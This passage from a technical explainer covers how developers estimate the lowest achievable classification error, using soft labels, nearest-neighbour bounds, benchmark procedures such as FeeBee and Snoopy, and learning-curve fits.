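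The estimate is too low in the opposite case, when the annotators have information the model lacks. If the annotators in world B also see a second photograph taken with a flash, they agree on every label and the estimate is zero. A model that gets only the dark photograph still cannot get its error below 12%. The formula does not use the inputs, so the developer cannot detect this mismatch from the calculation.

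### Calibrated soft labels can still mislead

A developer's soft labels, meaning the probabilities attached to each item, may come from the wrong source, such as votes on shrunken images or a doctor's sense of confidence. An obvious fix is to calibrate them. Soft labels are calibrated if 70% of the items with a soft label of 0.7 are cows, and likewise for every other value.

Ushio and colleagues use a simple case to show that calibrated soft labels are not enough for an accurate estimate. Suppose half the photographs show a cow and every photograph is clear, so the Bayes error is zero. If every photograph gets a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, because half the photographs do show a cow, but the estimator returns an error of 50%.

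Calibration only requires a soft label to be right on average over the items that share it. Replacing those items' different probabilities with their average can raise the estimate but never lower it, for the same reason that discarding a measurement never lowers the Bayes error. Calibrated soft labels therefore tend to overestimate the lowest possible error, while soft labels from a few votes tend to underestimate it.

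This matters if a developer considers using the model's own probabilities as soft labels. In world C, the grass model gives "cow" a probability of 88% when there is grass and 12% when there is none. Both probabilities are calibrated, but they give an estimated Bayes error of 12% when the true value is zero. The same happens with any calibrated classifier that picks its most probable answer. The error rate implied by its probabilities equals its actual error rate, so none of its error appears reducible.

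Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error for predicting whether ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, would accept a paper. They converted reviewers' average scores into calibrated probabilities of acceptance and got estimates between 6.8% and 9.6% for the years 2017 to 2023. These figures estimate the lowest possible error when predicting from the average score alone. Someone who had read the papers might do better, because two papers with the same average score can differ in ways that the people making the decision could see.

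Isotonic calibration avoids the problem if the soft labels correctly rank the items from least to most likely to be a cow and each item has one label drawn from the true labelling process. The values of the soft labels can be wrong. The method sorts the items by soft label, then finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the true labels in squared error. If five sorted items have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the third and fourth are out of order, so the method averages them and returns 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The estimated Bayes error is the mean of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or 20%. Five items are far too few in practice, because the guaranteed bound on the estimate's error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of items, so halving it takes eight times as many.

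For CIFAR-10, Ushio and colleagues used the votes on shrunken images as soft labels and the original label as the true one. Without calibration the estimate was far too high, and isotonic calibration brought it down to a plausible level. The choice of calibration method matters, because one alternative, which groups items into 25 bins, gave an estimate for Fashion-MNIST well above the error a real network had achieved.

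The grass model's probabilities would fail the ranking condition because the model ranks a cow on a beach, which is certainly a cow, below an empty meadow. The model gives only two scores, so isotonic calibration would return 88% and 12% again. Ranking errors can be just as systematic in human votes, and a developer with one true label per item can't directly rule them out.

### Rare classes

A hard task can have a low Bayes error if one answer is rare. Suppose 95% of photographs clearly show no cow and the other 5% are so blurred that a cow is present with probability 20%, so cows appear in 1% of all photographs. The best answer is always "no cow", so the Bayes error is 1%, and a program that ignores the photograph achieves it. In GoEmotions, the estimated Bayes error for deciding whether a comment expresses grief is 0.33%, but only about 0.3% of labels are grief, so a classifier that never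 answered "grief" would have about the same error.

Two other measures give no advantage to such a program. The balanced error rate is the average of the error rates on photographs with and without cows. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random photograph with a cow scores higher than a random one without, counting ties as half. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both.

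Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, derived the best possible values from soft labels. With $\theta$ as the share of cows, and $c$ and $c'$ as the soft labels of two independently chosen photographs,

$$\text{BER}^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\min\left(\frac{c}{\theta},\, \frac{1-c}{1-\theta}\right)\right], \qquad \text{AUC}^* = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{c(1-c'),\, c'(1-c)\}\big]}{2\theta(1-\theta)}$$

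In the example, the lowest possible balanced error is 2.0%, which a classifier can reach by answering "cow" for every blurred photograph. The highest possible AUC is 98%. The program that always answers "no cow" has no reducible error by the ordinary measure, but it has 48 percentage points of reducible error when measured by balanced error.

Both formulas divide by the share of the rarer class, which the developer usually has to estimate too, so the estimates become less reliable as that class gets rarer. Isotonic calibration works here under the same conditions as before. On simulated data with 20% positives, it brought the estimates close to the true values, while estimates from distorted soft labels without calibration missed by about ten times the width of the confidence interval.

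### People as a stand-in for the best classifier

Developers often skip these estimators and treat the human error rate as the lowest possible error. The resulting estimate depends on how they score the people.

One option is to score annotators against each other. Two independent labels for an item disagree with probability $2c(1-c)$, which is 21% over the photographs of world A and 12% over those of world B. In world A, a model that always gives the more probable label has an error of 12%, so it predicts an annotator's label better than a second annotator does. It can do this without knowing more about cows than the annotators, because it avoids their random slips. Inoshita cites 2022 simulations by Richie and colleagues that also show that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on a model's performance.

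The disagreement rate is still useful, because it confines the Bayes error to a range. Call the rate $D$. Then

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2} \;\le\; \text{Bayes error} \;\le\; D$$

The range is 12% to 21% in world A and 6.4% to 12% in world B. Two labels per item are enough, and the small-sample bias does not arise, because a disagreement rate is a plain average. (Methods that compare neighbouring items, covered in the next section, rely on the same algebra.)

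The other option is to score people against an independent check, such as a zoologist's verdict. A person who sees only what the model sees is one more classifier, so that person's error is an upper limit on the Bayes error. The Bayes error can be much lower, so a model that matches human error may still have room to improve. For example, the radiologists' grade for knee arthritis left out signs of pain that a network later found in the same kind of X-ray.

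### Two labels for every input

Repeated labels can also show how much of a model's uncertainty comes from randomness and how much from what the model has failed to learn. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance for a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, and the model can't distinguish them.

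With one label per scan, the ambiguous scans and the clear scans both produce half "yes" and half "no". With two independent labels per scan, ambiguous scans produce yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no equally often, while clear scans never produce a mixed pair.

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, write the split as follows. Take all the inputs on which the model gives the same output. Let $f$ be the true probability of the label "cow" for an input in that group, and $\eta$ the average of $f$ over the group. Then

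$$\underbrace{\eta(1-\eta)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(1-f)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(f)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is half the rate at which two labels for the same input disagree, so a developer can measure it directly. Take a model with a test error of 12% that attaches 88% confidence to every answer, and look at the photographs that it calls "cow":

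| World | Pairs that disagree | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flipped labels | 21.1% | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0 |
| B, coin flips | 12% | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.046 |
| C, shortcut | 0% | 0.106 | 0 | 0.106 |

These are the same noise and squared bias terms as before. A second label for each photograph is enough to measure them.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built the idea into training. A student who does not know an answer gains by looking at a neighbour's paper, and one who does know gains nothing. They trained models to predict one label for an input and then a second label after seeing the first. If $p(y)$ is the model's probability for label $y$ and $p(y \mid y)$ is its probability for $y$ after seeing that another annotator chose $y$, the epistemic variance is

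$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big(p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big)$$

If a model assigns 100% probability to a coin being fair, seeing one "heads" leaves its predicted probability of heads on the next flip at 50%, and $V$ is zero. If it instead assigns equal probability to the coin always landing heads and always landing tails, seeing one "heads" raises that prediction from 50% to 100%, and $V$ is 0.25.

On CIFAR-10H, Johnson and colleagues' best paired model predicted an epistemic variance of 0.054, and the actual squared distance between its probabilities and the annotators' shares was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks, whose prediction was based on how much its members disagreed, predicted 0.014 when the actual figure was 0.053. Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image. The actual figure rose to about 0.15 for both. The paired model's prediction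 rose to 0.153, but the ensemble's stayed at 0.014. The networks had made similar errors, so their disagreement was much smaller than their actual error.

The method depends on the model being calibrated on pairs, which is hard to achieve when the outputs are whole sentences. In a test where a small language model made statements about the digits of π, some of its confidence values were above 1, the highest value a calibrated model could give. Ciosek and colleagues show how to check and correct a two-class model's variance estimates using held-out pairs. They add a small amount of random noise to the model's outputs, and the error of the check then shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of pairs, a rate they proved no method can beat.

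Ahdritz and colleagues extend the approach from two labels to any number. Two labels are enough for a measure based on $f(1-f)$, but entropy needs more. On CIFAR-10H, their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became clearly more accurate with more than two labels per image. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly taken from odd angles or closely cropped, but people identified them easily, so a better model could help with them. The images with the highest aleatoric share were mostly of poor quality, although a few, such as one of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear and still divided the annotators.

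The guarantee covers the average over a group of inputs that the model treats alike, and does not identify which photograph in the group is ambiguous. It also requires repeated labels that are independent given the model's input. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once and so can't provide repeated labels. Independence would fail if both annotators saw the flash photograph while the model saw the dark one. Their labels would agree, and uncertainty that no model could remove using the dark photograph would be counted as reducible.

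### When the model's error is close to the estimate

If the developer has enough labels, has scored the model against the same kind of labels, and finds its error close to the estimated floor, that limits what the model can be getting wrong on the test source. Choosing the less probable label on any input adds $|2c-1|$ to the error on that input, and other inputs can't offset this because no model can beat the floor on any input. If annotators are unanimous about a subgroup and the model always contradicts them, the gap between error and floor is at least the subgroup's share of the data. In world C that gap is 12 points. On Fashion-MNIST it was 0.37 points, so apart from sampling error such a subgroup could make up at most about 0.4% of the images.

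A model that learned a wrong rule could still fail on that 0.4%, or on kinds of input missing from the test source, such as cows on beaches when every cow in the source stands on grass.

Which images a model still gets wrong is weaker evidence of whether its error is irreducible. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that the more accurate ones had their mistakes more concentrated on images with uncertain labels. A model approaching the lowest possible error would show this pattern, but so would a model that had learned a crude rule that fails on the images people also find hard.

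When a model's error is well below the estimate, the labels may come from different processes, as with the shrunken images, or something in the input may reveal the recorded label. For example, the model that uses the clerk's stamp has an error of 8% on the recorded labels, while fresh labels from equally careless clerks who ignore the stamp give a floor of 12%. The model's error rises to about 26% on those fresh labels, which the stamp cannot predict.

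The comparison doesn't work when the labels are biased. If the annotators in world D label bison as cows 95% of the time and make no other mistakes, the estimated floor is 0.6%. A model that calls every bison a cow reaches that floor and appears to have nothing left to learn. More votes from the same annotators would make the 0.6% estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

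## Estimating the lowest possible error from single labels

Most datasets record one label per input, so soft-label estimators have nothing to average. The developer can instead find a similar input and treat its label as a second label for the original. Suppose two photographs of the same field look almost alike, but one is labeled "cow" and the other "no cow". One label may be a mistake, or photographs like these may not show enough to decide. The photographs may also differ in a small detail that determines the correct label, such as a cow half hidden behind a tree. The disagreement is irreducible in the first two cases but not in the third, and no method that relies on similar inputs can fully rule out the third.

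### The nearest neighbour as a second labeller

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the most similar training item. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out how its error relates to the Bayes error. Let $p$ be the probability that an input carries the label "cow". With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is practically identical to the input, so its label is an independent draw with the same $p$. The two labels differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the classifier's error in the limit is

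$$E_{\text{NN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[2p(1-p)\big]$$

Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, give a short proof of the inequality. Let $a$ be the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so that the Bayes error $B$ is the average of $a$. Because $1-a$ is at least one half, $2a(1-a)$ is at least $a$, and $E_{\text{NN}}$ cannot be below $B$. Because the average of $a^2$ is at least the square of the average of $a$, $E_{\text{NN}}$ cannot exceed $2B(1-B)$. Together,

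$$B \;\le\; E_{\text{NN}} \;\le\; 2B(1-B)$$

Copying a single label therefore causes at most twice as many errors as the best possible rule. The developer can measure the nearest-neighbour error and wants to know $B$. Solving for $B$ gives the same range as the disagreement rate between two annotators, with the neighbour in place of the second annotator:

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2E_{\text{NN}}}}{2} \;\le\; B \;\le\; E_{\text{NN}}$$

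If $E_{\text{NN}}$ is 18%, the square root is 0.8 and the Bayes error $B$ lies between 10% and 18%. It is 10% if every label has the same 10% chance of being wrong, and 18% if 36% of the photographs are equally likely to get either label and the rest are clear. A classifier that has stalled at 12% narrows the range to between 10% and 12%, because its error is an upper limit on $B$, so at most 2 of its 12 percentage points are reducible.

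With $C$ classes, the lower limit becomes

$$B \;\ge\; \frac{E_{\text{NN}}}{1+\sqrt{1-\frac{C}{C-1}E_{\text{NN}}}}$$

The error of a vote among several neighbours comes closer to the Bayes error. For two classes and an odd number $k$ of neighbours, Devroye and colleagues show that the limiting error exceeds $B$ by at most $1/\sqrt{ke}$, where $e \approx 2.718$, or about 6 percentage points for 99 neighbours. With limited data, however, the 99th neighbour may differ a lot from the input.

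### Distant neighbours and missing features

The inequality holds for any source of data, however irregular, but only in the limit. Among 10,000 photographs, the nearest neighbour of a cow on a beach may be an empty beach in the same light. Such mismatches usually push the measured error above its limit, which makes the floor look too high and reducible error look like noise. (Too few votes per item had the opposite effect on soft-label estimates.)

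Collecting more data brings neighbours closer, but slowly when each input has many features. If the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ items with $d$ features, halving it takes $2^d$ times as many items. That is 8 times as many for 3 features and about a million times as many for 20, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 features.

Developers therefore rarely compare raw pixels. They pass each picture through a network already trained on other data, which turns it into a shorter list of numbers called an embedding, and look for neighbours among the embeddings. A good embedding places pictures of the same class close together, so developers need fewer items. However, an embedding is a summary of the picture, so it can raise the Bayes error but never lower it. Devroye and colleagues prove that the same holds for the limiting nearest-neighbour error.

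In world C, where the Bayes error is zero, suppose the developer uses an embedding that records the ground but not the animal. The nearest neighbour of a photograph with grass is another photograph with grass, and 88% of those show a cow. Two such labels disagree with probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%, so the inequality gives an estimated range of 12% to 21% for the Bayes error. In world A, an embedding that shows the cow perfectly gives the same range. In world C, the developer would therefore conclude that the grass model has no reducible error, when all of its error is reducible. This mistake is especially likely if the embedding comes from the stalled model itself, since a model that relies on grass may keep little information about anything else.

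### Three families of estimator

Density estimators estimate the label probabilities and use them to calculate the Bayes error. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each item and adds up the bumps within each class to get a smooth estimate of how common each kind of input is in that class. Bayes' formula then gives $p(c \mid x)$. If the bumps are too wide, they blur the classes together and the estimated error rises. If they are too narrow, each item dominates the estimate around it, so its label looks certain. Ushio and colleagues describe a 2021 method that instead fits an invertible transformation between the data and simple bell curves, for which the Bayes error can be calculated. An invertible transformation loses no information, so the Bayes error for the bell curves matches that of the data to the extent that the fit is accurate.

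Divergence estimators measure how far apart the classes lie. For two equally common classes, the Bayes error ranges from zero when they never overlap to 50% when they coincide. The exact error depends on the smaller of the two class probabilities at each input, which makes it hard to estimate. *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (2018) therefore uses a smoother measure, the Henze–Penrose divergence, which gives upper and lower bounds on the error. To compute it, the developer ignores the labels and joins all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links between items of different classes. Many such links mean that the classes overlap. *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018) adapts the idea to many classes. The older approach added up a bound for every pair of classes, which was slow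 and could give loose bounds.

*Learning to Benchmark* (2019) presents another divergence method, whose estimate converges to the exact Bayes error if the classes have smooth densities. The estimate's mean squared error shrinks as $N^{-2\gamma/(\gamma+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of items, $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ measures the smoothness. With $\gamma = 1$, halving the mean squared error takes 4 times as many items for 3 features and 1,024 times as many for 19. Ushio and colleagues object that the method also needs upper and lower limits on the densities, which a developer may not know.

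Nearest-neighbour estimators measure the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier and substitute it into the lower limit above. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses this estimate to assess defences against attackers who try to infer which website someone is visiting from encrypted traffic. The attacker's lowest possible error measures how well a defence protects the user, so an estimate that is too high would make the defence look safer than it is. Other nearest-neighbour estimators use several neighbours or extrapolate the error to unlimited data.

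*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared the three families on artificial two-class data whose lowest possible error could be computed, using 2,500 simulations for each type of data. Nearest-neighbour estimates were the most accurate overall. They needed at least 1,000 items per class to keep 95% of the estimates within a range of 5 percentage points, and 2,500 with as few as four features. Other estimators became more accurate than the nearest-neighbour ones as the number of features grew, but missed the 5-point target.

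### FeeBee

For real data, nobody knows the true Bayes error, so a single estimate cannot be marked right or wrong. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, avoid this problem by adding label noise, because a formula gives the resulting rise in the Bayes error. Their procedure, FeeBee, has four steps:

1. Take a dataset with $C$ classes and find the lowest error $s$ that any model has achieved on it. The Bayes error $B$ lies between 0 and $s$.
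2. Pick a share $r$ of the labels at random, in both the training and the test data, and replace each with a random class.
3. Calculate the range in which the new Bayes error must lie.
4. Run the estimator on the altered data, repeat for 11 values of $r$ from 0 to 1, and measure how far the estimates fall outside the range.

The range in the third step follows from the definition of the Bayes error. Replacing labels changes each probability from $p(c \mid x)$ to $(1-r)\,p(c \mid x) + r/C$. The most probable class stays the same, so the new Bayes error is

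$$B_r = B + r\left(1 - \frac1C - B\right)$$

With two classes, $B = 0$ and $r = 0.24$, this gives the 12% of world A, because half of the replacements happen to match the original label. Setting $B$ to its smallest and largest possible values gives the range:

$$r\left(1-\frac1C\right) \;\le\; B_r \;\le\; s + r\left(1-\frac1C-s\right)$$

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the best model at the time had an error of 0.5%. With 40% of the labels replaced, the Bayes error must lie between 36.0% and 36.3%, so an estimate of 45% is wrong.

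Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and three collections of reviews (IMDB, SST2 and YELP). They scored each estimator's lower and upper estimates of the Bayes error separately. A score of 0 means that the estimates never left the range, and random guessing scores 1. The lower estimates scored as follows, with two versions of the method that uses several neighbours:

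| Estimator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB | SST2 | YELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Density from neighbour counts | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 | – | 0.42 | – |
| Henze–Penrose divergence | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.44 | – |
| One neighbour | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| One-neighbour error inferred from several | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 | – |
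| Several neighbours | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Several neighbours, leaving one item out at a time | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.34 | – |
| Neighbour error extrapolated | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | – |

A dash means no score; some estimators ran out of memory or time on large datasets. One of the two versions that use several neighbours had the best score, or tied for it, on every dataset. For the upper estimates, no method was consistently best, and most scores were worse.

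These scores use the embedding and settings that suited each estimator best, which a developer would not know in advance. Renggli and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the settings that gave the lowest estimate on the original data. The scores for one neighbour and for the Henze–Penrose divergence then worsened by at most 0.01, while those for several neighbours worsened by up to 0.14 and those for kernel density by up to 0.69. The researchers therefore favour the first two estimators for practical use.

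FeeBee needs a strong existing model because it uses the best known error to set the upper end of the range in which the Bayes error should lie. On YELP, which has five classes, the best known error was 27.8%, so with 40% of the labels replaced at random, the range runs from 32% to 49%. The several-neighbour estimator scored a perfect 0.00 on YELP, although its estimates followed the rise in the Bayes error poorly.

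Using random label noise also favours the neighbour methods. On a nearly clean dataset, random replacement makes every label about equally unreliable, and the lower Cover–Hart limit then equals the Bayes error. Ambiguity concentrated in a few photographs, as in world B, would be a harder test. Wheat and colleagues built artificial data whose classes mixed at their edges, partly because they expected estimators to behave differently on such data than on data with random label errors. Ushio and colleagues have since extended FeeBee to balanced error and AUC, again with randomly injected noise.

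### Snoopy

*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes Snoopy, a tool that helps developers estimate whether a target accuracy is possible before they pay for training. The developer supplies a labelled dataset and a target. Snoopy converts the data into many embeddings, measures the one-nearest-neighbour error in each, and uses that error to calculate the Cover–Hart lower bound on the lowest possible error. If the smallest of these bounds is no higher than the error the target allows, Snoopy reports "realistic". Otherwise it reports "unrealistic".

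Taking the smallest estimate makes sense because limited data and lost information both push estimates up. The Cover–Hart limit can push them down, however, since it may lie below the true Bayes error. For an embedding $f$ and $n$ items,

$$\text{estimate} - B = \underbrace{\delta_f}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\gamma_{f,n}}_{\text{limited data}} - \underbrace{\Delta_f}_{\text{looseness of the limit}}$$

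The first and third terms are never negative, and the second is at least zero on average. If the sum of the first two is larger than the third for every embedding, no estimate is below $B$, so the smallest estimate is the most accurate. None of the terms can be measured in practice.

In World B, the third term is larger. With unlimited data and a perfect embedding, the one-neighbour error is 12%, which gives a lower limit of 6.4%. A developer aiming for 93% accuracy would conclude from this limit that the target is realistic, but no classifier can exceed 88%. With two classes, the estimate can be as low as half the Bayes error.

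Renggli and colleagues saw no falsely encouraging estimates from Snoopy in their experiments. They used the six datasets from FeeBee with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels randomised, along with versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which human annotators had mislabelled between 9% and 40% of the images. Snoopy's estimates were more accurate than those from any of the trained models it was compared with on the datasets with human errors. With random noise, they were usually as good or better, though a simple classifier trained on the embeddings did slightly better on IMDB and SST2.

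The estimate depended heavily on the choice of embedding. On IMDB, using one language model's embedding instead of another's doubled the gap between the estimate and the best known error. On SST2, the embedding that had been better on IMDB made the gap 1.5 times as large as the other did. A developer who relied on a single embedding could therefore badly overestimate the lowest possible error.

Snoopy took about 16 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100, compared with almost 10 hours to train a strong image network once. Correcting labels does not change which items are neighbours, so repeating the estimate after corrections takes a fraction of a second. In simulations, some developers alternated between correcting 1% of the labels and running Snoopy, and trained the expensive model only once Snoopy's output was "realistic". They often spent much less than developers who retrained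 after each round of corrections.

An "unrealistic" result needs more caution, because the dataset may be too small or every embedding may lack something important. A "realistic" result applies only to the recorded labels. In world D, for example, the nearest neighbours of a bison are other bison that the clerk also labelled "cow", so the labels agree and the estimated floor is zero.

### Why no estimator comes with a guarantee

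No estimator can remove these problems entirely. Devroye and colleagues prove that for any estimator and any number of items, there is a data source for which the estimate is off by almost 25 percentage points or more on average. Their proof compares two ways of producing labels.

If a trillion possible photographs are equally likely to turn up, a developer who collects 10,000 has a 99.995% chance of never seeing the same one twice. The labels could be assigned in two ways. In the first case, a new coin flip decides the label each time a photograph turns up, so the Bayes error is 50%. In the second, someone flipped a coin in advance for every possible photograph, and that photograph always gets the resulting label, so the Bayes error is zero. Without a repeat, the labels in both cases are 10,000 independent coin flips, and no estimator can tell the cases apart. An estimate of 25% is wrong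 by 25 points in both cases, and any other estimate is wrong by more in at least one.

The bad source in this proof depends on the size of the dataset, so the proof does not rule out a guaranteed rate at which the error on any one source shrinks as data accumulate. *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) shows that no such rate exists. For any estimation method and any sequence of error sizes that falls to zero, however slowly, some single source keeps the method's average error at or above that sequence at infinitely many dataset sizes. For example, the sequence could be one divided by the base-10 logarithm of the dataset size, which is still about 8 percentage points at a trillion items. Some estimators do converge to the Bayes error for every source, but a developer cannot know how much data that will take.

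Assumptions about the data can restore a guarantee. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, study the same problem for squared error, where again no estimator converges quickly for every source. They then analyse two estimators for cases where the average outcome changes only gradually from one input to the next. For the cow photographs, the equivalent assumption is that similar pictures have similar probabilities of the label "cow". This assumption rules out the permanent coin flips, but the developer has to make it without evidence from the labels, because 10,000 single labels look the same whether or not it holds.

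Single labels can prove that some error is reducible. If a nearest-neighbour classifier has 5% error on a test set where the stalled model has 12%, at least 7 points of the model's error are reducible, apart from sampling error, because a classifier that avoids them exists. An estimated floor of 12% does not prove that the model has reached the limit. The evidence is stronger if the estimate stays at 12% across embeddings trained on different data and no longer falls as the dataset grows, but neither check is conclusive. If a coin flip permanently set each photograph's label, the one-neighbour estimate would still be about 48% after a billion single labels, although the true value is zero. Collecting a second label for each of ten photographs would almost certainly distinguish these fixed labels from labels that vary each time.

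## Fitting learning curves to find the floor

The estimates so far used either several labels for one input or the labels of similar inputs. A developer can also look for the lowest possible error in the model's own results, by training the model on 1,000 examples, then on 3,000, 10,000 and so on, and plotting test error against the number of examples. If this plot, called the learning curve, flattens towards a horizontal line, the height of that line looks like the lowest error that any amount of data could bring.

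The standard formula for the curve is

$$e(n) = e_\infty + b\,n^{-a}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The term $b\,n^{-a}$ is the part of the error that more data removes, and the exponent $a$ sets how fast it goes. With $a = 0.5$, this part halves each time the data grow fourfold. The constant $e_\infty$ is the fitted floor.

Developers of large language models use a longer version with one such term for the amount of text and another for the number of parameters, and they usually predict cross-entropy instead of an error rate. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) repeats the common interpretation of that version's constant as the entropy of natural text, and therefore as the model's irreducible error.

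### How developers fit the curve

Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, fitted the standard formula to image classifiers. At each size below the full dataset they trained several classifiers on separate portions of the data, for example four classifiers on four quarters, to see how much the error varies by chance. Once the exponent $a$ has a fixed value, the formula is linear in $e_\infty$ and $b$, and weighted least squares finds both:

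$$\min_{e_\infty,\,b}\ \sum_i \sum_j \frac{1}{F_i\,\sigma_i^2}\big(e_{ij} - e_\infty - b\,n_i^{-a}\big)^2$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the test error of classifier $j$ at size $n_i$, $F_i$ is the number of classifiers at that size, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of their errors. The weights make noisy measurements count for less and stop a size with many classifiers from dominating the fit. Hoiem and colleagues repeated the fit for exponents between 0.01 and 0.99 and kept the best, with a small penalty for distance from 0.5, the value that most theory predicts. Citing a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, they note that measured exponents are often much smaller than 0.5.

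*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes a different routine as standard for language models. It compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses using a penalty (the Huber loss) that grows only linearly for large misses, so one bad training run has limited effect on the fit. Because no formula gives the best-fitting parameter values directly, a program starts from a grid of guesses (4,500 in the original 2022 recipe), improves each one step by step, and returns the best result.

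### What the floor contains

Hoiem and colleagues write the mean squared error of a model trained on $n$ examples as

$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More data removes only the last term, the variance, so the curve levels off at the noise plus the squared bias. Error rates behave in a similar way:

$$e_\infty = \text{Bayes error} + \text{lasting excess error}$$

The lasting excess is the error the learning method would still add with unlimited data from the same source. It is above zero if the model family cannot represent the right rule or if training keeps producing an easier one.

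The learning curve could therefore be identical in all three worlds, for example $0.12 + n^{-0.5}$. Error would then be 13% at 10,000 photographs and 12.1% at a million. In worlds A and B the floor of 12% is all Bayes error, and in world C it is all lasting excess, because the grass model goes on using grass however many photographs of the same mix it gets. A developer who knew the floor exactly would still not know which world it came from. (Photographs from elsewhere might lower it in world C, but they would start a different curve.)

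### Two curves that fit the same measurements

In practice the floor is also hard to estimate. Suppose a classifier's true learning curve is $0.08 + 1.26\,n^{-0.5}$, and the developer has measured its error at 10,000 and 100,000 examples. A curve with no floor, $0.137\,n^{-0.042}$, passes through the same two points.

| Training examples | Floor of 8% | No floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.26% | 9.26% |
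| 31,623 (midway on a logarithmic scale) | 8.71% | 8.82% |
| 100,000 | 8.40% | 8.40% |
| 1 million | 8.13% | 7.62% |
| 100 million | 8.01% | 6.27% |
| Unlimited | 8% | 0% |

Midway, the curves differ by 0.11 percentage points. A third measurement there, on 10,000 test items, would not distinguish them, because an error rate near 9% would have a standard error of 0.28 points. The developer would need about 260,000 test items just to make the gap twice the standard error.

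A short calculation shows why the floor is so sensitive. Take three training sizes, each larger than the last by the same factor, with errors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. The removable part of the error shrinks by the same proportion at each step, and solving for the constant gives

$$e_\infty = \frac{e_1 e_3 - e_2^2}{e_1 + e_3 - 2e_2}$$

With the errors in the middle column, the formula gives a floor of 8%. Raising $e_2$ by 0.11 points makes $e_2^2$ equal to $e_1 e_3$, and the floor drops to zero. If chance raises $e_2$ by one standard error, the formula gives 9.5%, which is higher than all three measurements. If chance lowers it by the same amount, the formula gives 8.4%. The denominator is a small difference between much larger numbers, so small measurement errors can change the estimated floor a lot.

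A real fit would use more than the three points in this calculation, but measuring over a wider range of dataset sizes helps most. At a million examples these two curves are half a point apart, nearly twice the standard error. Ruling out this zero-floor curve would still not rule out all others. An error term proportional to $n^{-0.005}$ shrinks by only about 1% each time the data grow tenfold, so no realistic experiment could distinguish it from a constant.

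The distinction may also matter less to the developer than the last row suggests. Even on the curve with no floor, halving the 8.4% error would take roughly four trillion examples. But neither curve shows that a better method would need that many.

### Large floors from curves that have none

Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, tested what the standard fit returns when the true floor is zero. The horizontal axis in this work is a resource $t$ such as computing power, parameter count or response time, not the number of training examples, but the fitted formula is the same. The simulated errors followed

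$$\text{error} = \exp\!\big(-[\,k\ln(t/t_0)\,]^{\beta}\big)$$

where $k$ and $t_0$ set the scale. With $\beta = 1$ this is an ordinary power law. With a smaller $\beta$ the improvement slows down more, yet the error still goes to zero as the resource grows. Each simulated curve had 11 points, spread over a 160-fold range of the resource, with random noise of about 2%.

| $\beta$ of the simulated curve | True floor | Fitted floor, as a share of the lowest observed error |
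|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 98% |

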